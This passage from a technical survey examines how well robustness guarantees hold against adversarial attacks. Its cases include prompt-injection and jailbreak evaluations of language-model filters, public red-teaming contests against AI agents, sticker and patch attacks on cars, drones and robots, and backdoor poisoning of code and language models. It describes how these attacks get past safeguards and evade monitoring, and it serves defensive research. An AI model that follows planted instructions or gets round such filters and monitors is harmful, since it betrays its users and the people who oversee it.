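| MetaSecAlign | Text written for each scenario | Yes | Probably |

The second and third rows matter most for guarantees against fixed attacks, because an attacker could bypass those defences without seeing the input, using text the developers had left out of $\mathcal{T}$. MetaSecAlign's training has the same weakness. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that MetaSecAlign stopped nearly all template attacks but had gaps that attacks trained by reinforcement learning could exploit. The paper argues that such attacks will fall outside any fixed set of training examples.

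### How strong should the test attacker be?

Jain and colleagues object to assuming that attackers have unlimited computing power. They propose limiting how often the attacker may run the model, since attacks on language models take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. Under such a limit, a defence that increases the computation needed would have practical value. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* takes the opposite view, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that rest on computational difficulty, but only when the difficulty is comparable to that of breaking encryption, which rules out defences that a cluster of graphics processors could break in a day.

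A limit on computation would have made little difference for these defences. When the evolutionary search succeeded on AgentDojo, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. By comparison, Jain and colleagues allowed their attacker 513,000 runs of the model.

A stronger objection is that these tests can give the attacker unrealistic access. When Nasr and colleagues tested the filters, their search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a real attacker would rarely see. Someone who hides an instruction in an email may not learn what the assistant did with it. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) answer part of this objection in *PISmith*, where the attacker can query the defended model but sees only its output. Current defences remained vulnerable on the 13 benchmarks they used. Their attacker still needs many tries, but anyone who can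 buy the same product can practise on their own account first.

Jain and colleagues also doubt that white-box tests are useful for open models, because an attacker who has the parameters can instead retrain the model to stop refusing. This argument applies to jailbreaks but not to prompt injection. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who cannot retrain the victim's assistant but may well have a copy of the same open model to test attacks on.

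*RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, claims robustness only against attacks chosen independently of the defended model and treats adaptive attacks as a separate question. Its researchers ran Yin and colleagues' adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence it never succeeded, so its search had no success to build on. They do not count this as evidence of robustness, because a search that never gets started does not show what a better one would find. The result also supports Tramèr and colleagues' view that running a ready-made adaptive attack is no substitute for studying the particular defence.

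Testers can report results for attackers of several strengths instead of choosing one. *Beware the Black-Box* did this in 2020 for nine image defences, using black-box attackers, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* did so in 2026 for language models. The most robust model in the second paper's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when it had the full budget. Resistance also fell when a more capable model wrote the attacks, so a developer who tests with today's models may overestimate how well a defence will work against attacks written by next year's.

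Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defences by their results, because the benchmarks and searches varied between defences. They also grant that filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. This is useful if most attackers copy what they find online, as Brown and colleagues expected for patches. But we have to weigh that benefit against the ordinary tasks that the assistant no longer completes with a filter installed.

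### Defences that held up

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports a 2026 experiment in which researchers hid secrets in a model's instructions and built an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. They tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was a check in ordinary program code that examined each reply before the user saw it, and 15,000 attacks on it produced no leak.

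The check works on the output, so its developers did not have to predict which inputs an attacker would try. It suits this task because the program can be given the secret it must not release. An ordinary program can't as easily recognise that the assistant is about to send an email its user never wanted. The 15,000 attacks also came from a single attacker, and another might find a way to disguise the secret.

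Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defences in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted text cannot add an action to the plan. The researchers say their attack would certainly have failed against these defences in most of the scenarios. The twelve defences they tested, all of which they broke, are therefore not a fair sample of all published defences. But planning in advance works only for tasks whose steps don't depend on what the assistant reads. An assistant told to do whatever a colleague's email asks has to read the email before it can plan.

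## Trials on vehicles and deployed language systems

In most of the re-tests, the attacker could practise on the target system, often with a score after every attempt. In practice, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign rarely knows what software the next car runs, and a company that offers a chatbot can monitor how people use it. Trials on vehicles and public products come closer to these conditions, but road trials are slow and usually involve few attempts.

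### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known road test, also one of the earliest, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*) stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a 45 mph speed limit. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the classifier gave the wrong label every time. They then filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and the classifier gave the speed-limit label to 84.8% of the frames they checked.

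The researchers tested a classifier they had built themselves, not a commercial car's software. They used its parameters to design the stickers and cropped each frame by hand so that the sign filled the picture. With random crops that kept most of the sign in view, the success rate fell to about 70%. A car also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene before a classifier can read it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that the result extended to detectors, although Eykholt and colleagues later adapted their method to attack one.

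### Realistic light and angles

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) tested patches on 14,651 signs from real street photographs, far more than it would be practical to photograph with stickers attached. They worked out each sign's perspective and lighting, and their software drew the patch onto the sign to match. To match the lighting, it multiplied the patch's pixel values by one number and added another, so each sign has its own affine map.

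The attacker knew the detector and made one patch for each type of sign. With patches of 10 by 10 inches, the share of signs that three ordinary detectors missed or misread rose by 11 to 18 percentage points. In a simpler version of the benchmark, with 11 types of sign, the researchers compared these patches with patches made for and tested on drawn signs, which earlier work had often used.

| Detector | Success on drawn signs | Success on real signs |
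|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |

Lighting mattered more than perspective. When the researchers left out the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 14 points on one detector and 23 on another. But larger patches could make up for much of the loss. Two 10-by-20-inch patches per sign made the ordinary detectors miss or misread 50% to 73% of signs in the main benchmark.

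*REAP* also directly compares fixed and input-adaptive patches on adversarially trained detectors. On Faster R-CNN, a patch made for each individual sign succeeded 16.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for one patch per sign type. The rates were 28.2% and 17.7% on YOLOF, and 2.7% and 0.1% on DINO. Tailoring the patch to the individual sign therefore raised the success rate on all three detectors, by at most 11 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues treat the individual rate as an upper bound for every kind of attacker, but this holds only if their search always found the best patch.

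### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sign-hiding attacks on four recent cars from popular American-market brands. They used the three published attacks that had already transferred between academic models in physical tests, including one by Eykholt's group. Without access to the cars' software, they designed the stickers for each attack using two open detectors, one at a time. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs (one recognises both), which gave 30 combinations of attack, source detector, car and sign.

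The researchers drove each car past each sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The attacks failed every time for 28 of the 30 combinations of car and sign, and succeeded every time for the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other academic models.

Both successes were against stop-sign recognition on the same car, and one used an attack that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its own paper. The six stickers had an average success rate of 33.3% in that test, but the risk from a fixed transformation depends on the best sticker, which never failed there. Someone who can buy or rent the same car model can try several stickers and keep the one that works.

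A sticker that failed in all three trials may still work sometimes. One that worked 60% of the time would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts all sales by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), claims consistent success against a commercial system in real driving. This is compatible with the later result, since other systems may not share that system's weakness.

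### Why a car may still see the sign

To explain the low success rate, Wang and colleagues tested what cars do after recognising a sign. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. Because one brief recognition is enough for such a car to display a sign, a sticker meant to hide a sign must work throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to be recognised only once.

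Suppose the approach has $m$ stages, each long enough for the car to remember a sign, and an attack succeeds at each stage independently with probability $q$. The chances of hiding a real sign and of making a fake one appear are

$$q^m\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-q)^m$$

With five stages and $q=0.5$, these probabilities are 3% and 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to stickers printed and filmed outdoors, against a detector the attacker knew. One hiding attack succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but they estimated that it would hide the sign on 6.6% of approaches. For a second hiding attack, the figures were 87.1% of frames and 45.1% of approaches, while fake signs from the same paper reached 87.6%.

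Memory can't explain all the failures on the commercial cars, because every sticker failed on the one car without memory and the only successes were on a car that had it. Poor transfer from the open detectors is at least as likely a cause. The formula also assumes that the stages are independent, but a sticker that fails at one distance may well fail at the next.

In the fixed-transformation model, the natural input here is the whole approach to a sign, and the classifier $h$ is the car's complete recognition system, including its memory. The error rate on separate photographs can be far higher or lower than this system's error rate over whole approaches. Other parts of the car also affect whether an attack changes its driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that an attack can make a detector miss its target over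 70% of the time without changing how the vehicle drives. It also cites patches on the road surface that made automated steering leave the lane before a driver could react.

### Drones and robots

Some control systems amplify an attack's effect. Drones that follow a person usually draw a box around them in the camera image and fly to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the software draw the box too small. The drone reacts as though the person were moving away and flies closer. The pattern then has to keep working as the umbrella fills more of the image.

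The researchers built drones around tracking models they knew, and the umbrella always brought these drones close enough to be captured, crashed or attacked through their sensors. They also tested three commercial drones (the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1) without knowing their software, and these demonstrations ended in captures or crashes. The attack is fixed in that one umbrella pattern can work for people and backgrounds its maker never filmed.

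Patches also work on robots controlled by a single large model. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a model that directs a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. A printed square 18 centimetres wide, standing in the workspace and facing the camera, reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. The attacker benefits from the fixed camera, whose view of the patch is much steadier than a passing car's.

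Some fixed patterns work without optimisation. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. A vehicle that estimates distance with two cameras calculated that part of the car was closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that ordinary repeated patterns such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

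Robots whose models can read are also vulnerable to printed words. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put misleading signs in view of four AI systems, including a real robotic vehicle. According to The Decoder, the signs succeeded in more than 87% of the physical tests. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* adds that the vehicle was a miniature in a hallway, and that its model followed the sign even as its output noted that the vehicle might hit something.

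In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested 20 printed messages on a sorting robot, using three scene layouts and three phrasings of the user's command. Hiding all text from the model stopped every attack, a second verification step stopped 85–100%, and a warning in the prompt stopped 75–100%. The last two figures depend on the 20 messages chosen, as with any static test set. Hiding all text should also stop new messages, but a robot that sorts parcels may need to read their labels.

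### Thousands of hours of attacks on a chatbot

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes filters that check both what users send and what the model replies. Anthropic red-teamed an early version by inviting outsiders to try to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from a model behind the filters. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

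Grading in the paper was stricter than in most of the suffix experiments. A reply counted only if it covered a minimum number of topics from a list written for the question, so avoiding a refusal was not enough.

The early filters also refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points over the unfiltered model, and required 23.7% more compute. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a protected model on eight levels of questions. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A few thousand hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak therefore don't prove that none exists, particularly when the filters change between tests.

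The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It reported in December 2025 that it had found one in every system it tested. For two models released six months apart, the time needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. These times depend on the experts' skill, but developers can work to increase them even when every system can be broken.

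Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that judges each reply in the context of the conversation, uses two stages of filters, and draws on signals from inside the model. Various versions were attacked by the UK institute, its American counterpart, the research organisation FAR.AI, and red-teamers recruited with help from HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws. Outside testers make the results more credible, but Anthropic still decides which versions they attack and which results it publishes.

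### Universal strategies

In these tests, "universal" has a broader meaning than in the suffix experiments. *Constitutional Classifiers* defines universal jailbreaks as prompting strategies that systematically get past a model's safeguards. A person can reuse such a strategy on many questions and reword parts of it for each one, whereas Zou and colleagues' suffixes stayed identical across questions.

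A reusable strategy is more complex than appending a suffix, but it could still count as a single transformation, like the rule on the number line that moved only inputs close to the threshold. But if a person reads a refusal, changes the wording and tries again, the final prompt depends on the chatbot's replies as well as the question, so it can't be described as a function of the question alone.

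The learning guarantees are of little use against such strategies. A defender can count all suffixes of 20 tokens, but nobody can list every way a person might rephrase a question, so nobody can train against the worst one. Even a proof that no suffix works would not rule out a successful strategy. Red-teaming covers fixed strings as well, since participants may use them. If skilled people who can use any method find no universal strategy in thousands of hours, an easily found universal suffix is also unlikely.

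Some questions may be unsafe even without a universal jailbreak. A strategy that worked on four of the ten questions would not have counted as universal, although its error rate would be 40%. Different strategies might also cover all ten questions between them, as with the day and night stickers.

### Competitions with over a million attacks

Public competitions collect many more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending messages or making purchases. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3.3%, succeeded.

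The paper nevertheless reports attack success rates near 100% across models and scenarios. Repeated attempts can explain the difference, since an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 3.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. It also reports that attacks often transferred between models and tasks, so an attacker who starts from a prompt that worked elsewhere may need far fewer attempts.

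A later competition tested AI agents against instructions planted in material they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) compiled 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, covering 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. The organisers took up to nine attacks for each pair of model and behaviour, but some pairs had none. Where attacks are missing, the model may have resisted well, or participants may have spent their time on easier targets.

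According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the company Gray Swan ran this type of competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026. The scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as deleted data, leaked private information and unintended payments. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

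Volunteers in a contest work for a prize, report what worked and usually stop when the contest ends, while a criminal can spend months on one target and keep the method secret. But many criminals are less skilled than the best volunteers, and they risk losing their accounts or being prosecuted. A real attacker could therefore need more or fewer hours than the volunteers did.

### Monitoring and repair

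In the theorems, the classifier stays the same while attacks arrive, but a company that runs its own model can change the filters as soon as it discovers an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* credits Anthropic staff with monitoring the filters on real traffic. A fixed string is especially easy to deal with once noticed, because a program can search for exact copies.

Widespread copying makes a fixed string more worrying for defenders, but it also exposes the string sooner. Suppose monitoring has an independent 1% chance of noticing each use, and the company blocks the string the first time this happens. The string then lasts for 100 uses on average, whether one person sends it 100 times or 100 people send it once each, and its chance of surviving 500 uses is below 1%. A strategy that people reword each time leaves fewer exact matches and may last longer.

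Bans on suspicious accounts mainly hinder the search for an attack. The highest median for Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search was 110 queries. If a company noticed every suspicious query and closed an account after ten, a search of that length would use up 11 accounts. Red-teamers work with the company's permission, and if they are exempt from bans, their tests can understate the effort a real attacker would need.

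The value of a repair depends on how quickly the attacker finds a replacement. Suppose an attacker starts a new search whenever the company blocks the current jailbreak, and each jailbreak lasts one hour. If a search takes ten minutes, the attacker has a working jailbreak 86% of the time, compared with about 13% if it takes seven hours. The increase in search time that the UK institute measured would therefore matter a great deal to a company that repairs its filters within an hour, and much less to one that takes a month.

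Competitions also help developers repair their models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition whose organisers gave each participating developer the complete data on attacks against its own models, and gave all the data to the British and American government institutes. They published only some of the attacks on open models and kept the rest private. This makes the attacks harder to copy, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a later model resists new attacks or only the ones its developer has received.

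Fixes work far less well outside a company's own servers. Once someone has downloaded an open model, its developer can't add a filter to that copy, and a suffix that works on it will keep working. Wang and colleagues informed all four car manufacturers of their results, but a fix protects only the cars that receive it, and the sticker stays on the sign until somebody removes it. A printed sticker can't change in response to traffic, whereas *Beyond Crash* (2026) steered a small test vehicle by switching between patches on a phone screen.

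Monitoring also misses some attacks. A rise in detected jailbreaks can mean that more people are trying or that the filters have improved. Unnoticed attacks matter most for the error rate, but they appear in neither a company's records nor its published results. A car maker may likewise never learn that a sticker made one of its cars miss a sign.

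## Attacks that a fixed transformation does not describe

A jailbreak strategy that depends on the chatbot's replies can't be written as a single map from questions to prompts. Other attacks break different assumptions of the model. The table lists the assumption each kind of attack breaks and a possible way to fix the model.

| Attack | Assumption it breaks | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A change optimised for each image or prompt | The attacker chooses before seeing the input | Use the pointwise robust risk |
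| A trained generator that writes a suffix for each prompt | The transformations are simple | Add every generator of a given size to the set |
| Repeated queries and conversations | The altered input depends only on the original input | Replace transformations with plans that cover every possible reply |
| Changing screens, and instructions planted to suit a task | One change has to serve in all surroundings | Allow a separate transformation for each kind of surroundings |
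| Edits that change the meaning | The correct label stays the same | Judge the answer by the altered input's own correct label |
| Backdoors planted during training | The training examples are honest | Include the trigger in the set and allow for some false examples |

### Changes made for each input

An attacker who optimises a new suffix for each prompt is choosing a function from prompts to suffixes. A set $\mathcal{T}$ containing every such function would cover this attack, but the bound for finite sets requires a number of training examples that grows with the logarithm of the size of $\mathcal{T}$. That logarithm is 312 when the attacker uses one 20-token suffix for all prompts, and 312 times the number of possible prompts when the attacker can choose a different suffix for each. The bound would then require more training examples than there are possible prompts.

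Using the pointwise robust risk directly is better, because the number of examples the 2026 bagging learners need doesn't depend on how many alterations the attacker has. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, fitting the suffix to the request raised the average success rate by about nine percentage points.

A trained generator is a language model that reads a prompt and writes a suffix for it. Its maker fixes it before the test prompts arrive, so it counts as a single transformation, but one from a much larger set than the constant suffixes. If the generator samples its suffixes randomly, each random seed gives one transformation, and the average success rate over seeds can't exceed that of the most successful seed.

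Montasser and colleagues bound the VC dimension of the composed class when the classifier and the transformation are both neural networks. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, the bound is

$$(L_h+L_T)\,(P_h+P_T)$$

where $L_h$ and $L_T$ are the numbers of layers in the two networks and $P_h$ and $P_T$ are their numbers of parameters. A generator with 30 layers and a billion parameters raises the figure for the earlier 50-layer classifier from 1.25 billion to 82 billion.

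Counting the possible generators gives a lower figure, and this method also applies to generators that output discrete tokens. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, there are at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ generators of this design, which adds about 16 billion to the 1.25 billion. Nobody could collect that many labelled prompts, but the figure doesn't grow with the number of possible prompts.

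### Attacks that use feedback

In a query-based attack, the attacker sends an altered input, reads the output and uses it to choose the next alteration. A conversation over several turns works similarly, except that the chatbot also takes the earlier turns into account.

How much the feedback helps depends on how much each reply reveals. Suppose an attacker sends separate prompts, learns only whether each one succeeded, and stops at the first success. Every reply before that only reports a failure, so the attacker could have written the whole list of attempts in advance. The bound for $N$ fixed attacks therefore applies, so the chance of success within $N$ attempts is at most $N$ times the fixed-transformation risk.

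If the attacker can tell a flat refusal from a partial answer, a plan for ten attempts must specify the next prompt after every possible sequence of failures, which takes 1,023 prompts instead of ten. With 20-token suffixes, the logarithm of the number of plans rises from about 3,100 to 319,000. A learning bound could still be useful at that size. But if each reply comes with a score from 1 to 100, the plan needs about $10^{18}$ prompts, and enlarging the set to include every such plan no longer gives a useful bound. Developers therefore have good reason not to show users a filter's confidence score.

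Feedback can make an attack much more successful. Against the model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist suffixes, the two methods that used its replies to improve their attacks succeeded more than seven times as often as newly fitted suffixes. These two methods could also reword the whole request, so feedback accounts for only part of the difference.

### Attacks that suit their surroundings

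An attacker can adapt an attack without seeing the exact input. A patch on a screen can change as the camera moves, as in the trial in which switching patches on a phone steered a small vehicle. Someone who plants instructions in a document can write them to suit the task a user will probably give an assistant.

Suppose the attacker can tell only which of $k$ groups the input belongs to, such as a range of viewing angles or a kind of task. Let $g(x)$ be the group. An attacker who picks the best transformation for each group causes an error rate of

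$$R_g(h)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \Pr\bigl(g(x)=j\ \text{ and }\ h(T(x))\neq y\bigr)$$

This risk lies between the fixed-transformation risk and the pointwise robust risk. Each term is at most $R_{\text{fix}}(h)$, so the total is at most $k R_{\text{fix}}(h)$. The total equals this bound in the day and night sticker example, which has two groups.

Enlarging the set of transformations lets the model describe an attacker who chooses one for each group of inputs. With $N$ transformations and $k$ groups, there are $N^k$ possible assignments, so the logarithm of the set's size grows only by a factor of $k$. For patches of 50 by 50 pixels and eight ranges of viewing angle, this logarithm is about 480,000, which is small next to a VC dimension in the billions. For planted texts of 200 tokens and 100 kinds of task, it is about 312,000. However, the defender has to guess the groups,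 and an attacker who distinguishes tasks more finely has transformations outside the set.

Tailoring probably accounts for part of the rise from 30% to 100% that Nasr and colleagues found on an undefended model, but the tailored attack also had many more tries.

### Edits that change the right answer

Inserting "not" into a film review can turn praise into criticism. A classifier that then changes its answer is correct, but the fixed-transformation risk counts the new answer as an error because it compares that answer with the original label.

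*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) calls a transformation $1-\beta$ consistent if it leaves the correct label unchanged with probability $1-\beta$. Error rates measured with the old and new labels can then differ by at most $\beta$, because the labels themselves differ on only that fraction of inputs. For example, if a patch hides or changes the object in 3% of pictures, the error rate measured with the old labels is off by at most three percentage points.

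The 84% success rate of Kimhi and colleagues' "plate" patch at its worst positions may include some errors of this kind.

Enlarging the set of transformations makes this problem worse. Montasser and colleagues cite Brenier's theorem that, under mild conditions, some map turns any distribution of numerical inputs into any other. They see this as a strength, because a rich enough set can represent any change in the data. Such a set may also include a map that swaps pictures of bananas with pictures of toasters. If the original labels still count as correct, a two-class classifier that misclassifies 1% of ordinary pictures misclassifies 99% of swapped ones. No classifier can then have a fixed-transformation risk below 50%.

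The better repair is to judge each answer by the correct label of the altered input. The defender can then no longer create new labelled examples just by applying $T$ to existing ones, because someone has to label the altered inputs again.

### Triggers planted during training

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who also wants the model to behave normally without the trigger, so ordinary evaluations can miss the backdoor.

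*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) proposes two kinds of trigger for models that read computer programs. Both add dead code, which has no effect on what the program does. A fixed trigger inserts the same dead code into every program, so adding it is a fixed transformation. A grammatical trigger draws the dead code at random according to a set of rules, so it corresponds to a family of transformations, as does a printed patch seen from random angles.

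The fixed-transformation risk of the finished classifier covers both kinds if $\mathcal{T}$ contains them. But the learning theorems no longer apply, because they assume that no attacker has tampered with the training data. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and the second is 0 in all clean data. The trigger adds 3 to the second coordinate. An attacker adds several copies of (−1, 3) to the training data with the false label "positive". A classifier that predicts "positive" when the sum of the coordinates is above zero fits all the training data. It makes no errors on clean inputs, but it predicts "positive" for every input that contains the trigger.

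A defender who knew the trigger could add it to the clean examples and train against the worst transformation, and the true labels would outvote the false ones. In general, if the attacker replaces a share $\rho$ of the training examples, every error rate on the sample changes by at most $\rho$. The earlier proof for worst-case training then gives

$$R_{\text{fix}}(\hat h)\le \mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon+2\rho$$

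The source-code paper cites earlier backdoor studies that poisoned 5% to 20% of the data, which would add 10 to 40 percentage points to the bound. But according to the title of the 2025 paper, attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples. If so, those examples are a tiny share of a large training set, the addition is much smaller, and the defender loses little when the trigger is known.

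The defender rarely knows the trigger, and some backdoors are designed to keep it hidden. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes a 2022 construction in which the attacker modifies the model directly so that it checks for a digital signature. A signature depends on the message, so the trigger differs from input to input, and only someone with the secret key can compute it. Testers who can only query the model can't detect the backdoor. The 2026 paper argues that poisoning the training data can plant only backdoors that the learner is able to learn.

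### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

Except for backdoors that need a key, a defender could in principle repair the model for each of these attacks, but only after anticipating it. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a benchmark of many types of image attack, on which the best defence was only 3.3% robust against the most damaging type. They argue that developers should also plan how to update a model quickly once a new type of attack appears.

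*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that does not require specifying a set of transformations. The attacker knows the classifier and the clean test inputs, and may replace any number of those inputs with anything. Each replacement is scored against its own correct label, so the guarantee also covers edits that change an input's meaning. The attacker may also add training examples, but only with correct labels, so the guarantee does not cover backdoors that rely on false labels.

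In return, the learner may abstain on some inputs, and it sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it answers. It must be able to abstain because some test inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. It needs the batch because an attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can fill the test set with copies of it.

Goldwasser and colleagues carried out this attack on classifiers of handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they found one misclassified image and made 3,000 copies, slightly changing one pixel in each. SelectiveNet, an existing method that abstains without looking at the test batch, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% under the attack. The second figure presumably covers only the altered letters, since they made up only half of the test set. A simple version of the new method, which trains a second classifier to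 tell test inputs from training inputs, achieved low error while rejecting few ordinary letters.

The main algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Find another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test batch, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

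The proof assumes that the true labelling rule is in the class. Suppose $h$ mislabelled more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test batch without abstaining. The true rule would then agree with $h$ on the training examples and disagree with it on those test inputs, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, and clean test inputs come from the same distribution, so it rarely abstains on those either.

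With $n$ training examples, $n$ test inputs and a class of VC dimension $d$, the share of errors and the share of clean test inputs on which the learner would abstain are both at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}$$

For $d=10$ and $n=60{,}000$, the bound on both errors and abstentions is 7.5%. Bringing both down to 1% takes about 4.6 million training examples and as many test inputs. The learner can also lower one bound by raising the other. With 60,000 training examples and 60,000 test inputs, limiting errors to 1% raises the bound on abstentions to 56%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the square-root rate for every class, apart from logarithmic factors.

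### The price of abstaining

The limit on abstentions applies only to inputs that the attacker left alone. If a patch appears in every image, the learner may abstain on all of them and still satisfy the theorem. For a car approaching a stop sign, abstaining could be as bad as a sticker that hides the sign, unless the car can recognise the sign another way.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on each abstention. A wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs a smaller amount $\alpha$, and the learner's average cost is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

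$$\alpha\cdot(\text{share of inputs altered})+\frac{2d\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Their learner considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses when to abstain so as to minimise the highest cost it would incur if any one of them were correct. One of its options is to abstain on exactly the altered inputs, so it does about as well as if it knew which those were. With the same $d$ and $n$ as before, $\alpha=0.1$ and a tenth of the inputs altered, the average cost is at most about 1.6%. If the attacker alters every input, the bound rises to 10.6%, slightly more than the cost of always abstaining.

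Results with deep networks have been less encouraging. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Rejectron on traffic signs and found that it missed some imperceptible perturbations that caused errors. It also rejected harmlessly altered pictures, such as slightly brightened ones, that the underlying classifier labelled correctly. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which assumes an exact search over a class of limited VC dimension and allows the classifier to abstain on any altered input.

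An exact search can also take too much computing time. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that letting the learner reject the whole test set instead of single inputs doesn't help, because an efficient learner of either kind can be turned into one of the other if nothing is known about the training distribution. Such a learner would solve a long-standing open problem, even for classifiers with a flat boundary. They give an efficient method for these classifiers if the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before the test.

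A learner that must answer every time again has to assume something about the attacker. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) lets the learner see the unlabelled test batch but assumes a known list of allowed changes. It compares the learner with the best classifier against a stronger attacker, who may replace an input with any other input if allowed changes to the two could give the same result. If the real attacker can shift a number by 1.5, the stronger one can shift it by 3. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, no classifier does better than a coin toss against shifts of 3, so the comparison gives no useful guarantee.

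### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Cameras and chatbots usually have to respond to each input as it arrives. In the theory of this setting, an attacker inserts inputs into a stream of genuine ones, and the learner sees the correct label after each round. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but abstaining counts only if the input was genuine.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, show that a learner who knows the distribution of genuine inputs can make few mistakes and rarely abstain on genuine inputs, even against an attacker who adapts to everything that has happened so far. For a million inputs and a VC dimension of 10, their learner makes at most about 480 mistakes and abstains on at most two genuine inputs on average.

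The worst-case error is higher if the learner doesn't know the distribution, even when the attacker fixes all the inserted inputs in advance. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that mistakes and abstentions on genuine inputs can then total at least on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Their attacker divides the stream into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, only one of which is genuine, and the learner can't tell which. In each round, the learner has about a $1/\sqrt{T}$ chance of abstaining on a genuine input if it abstains, and a chance of the same order of making a mistake if it answers. Over $T$ rounds, these chances add up to an expected total on the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

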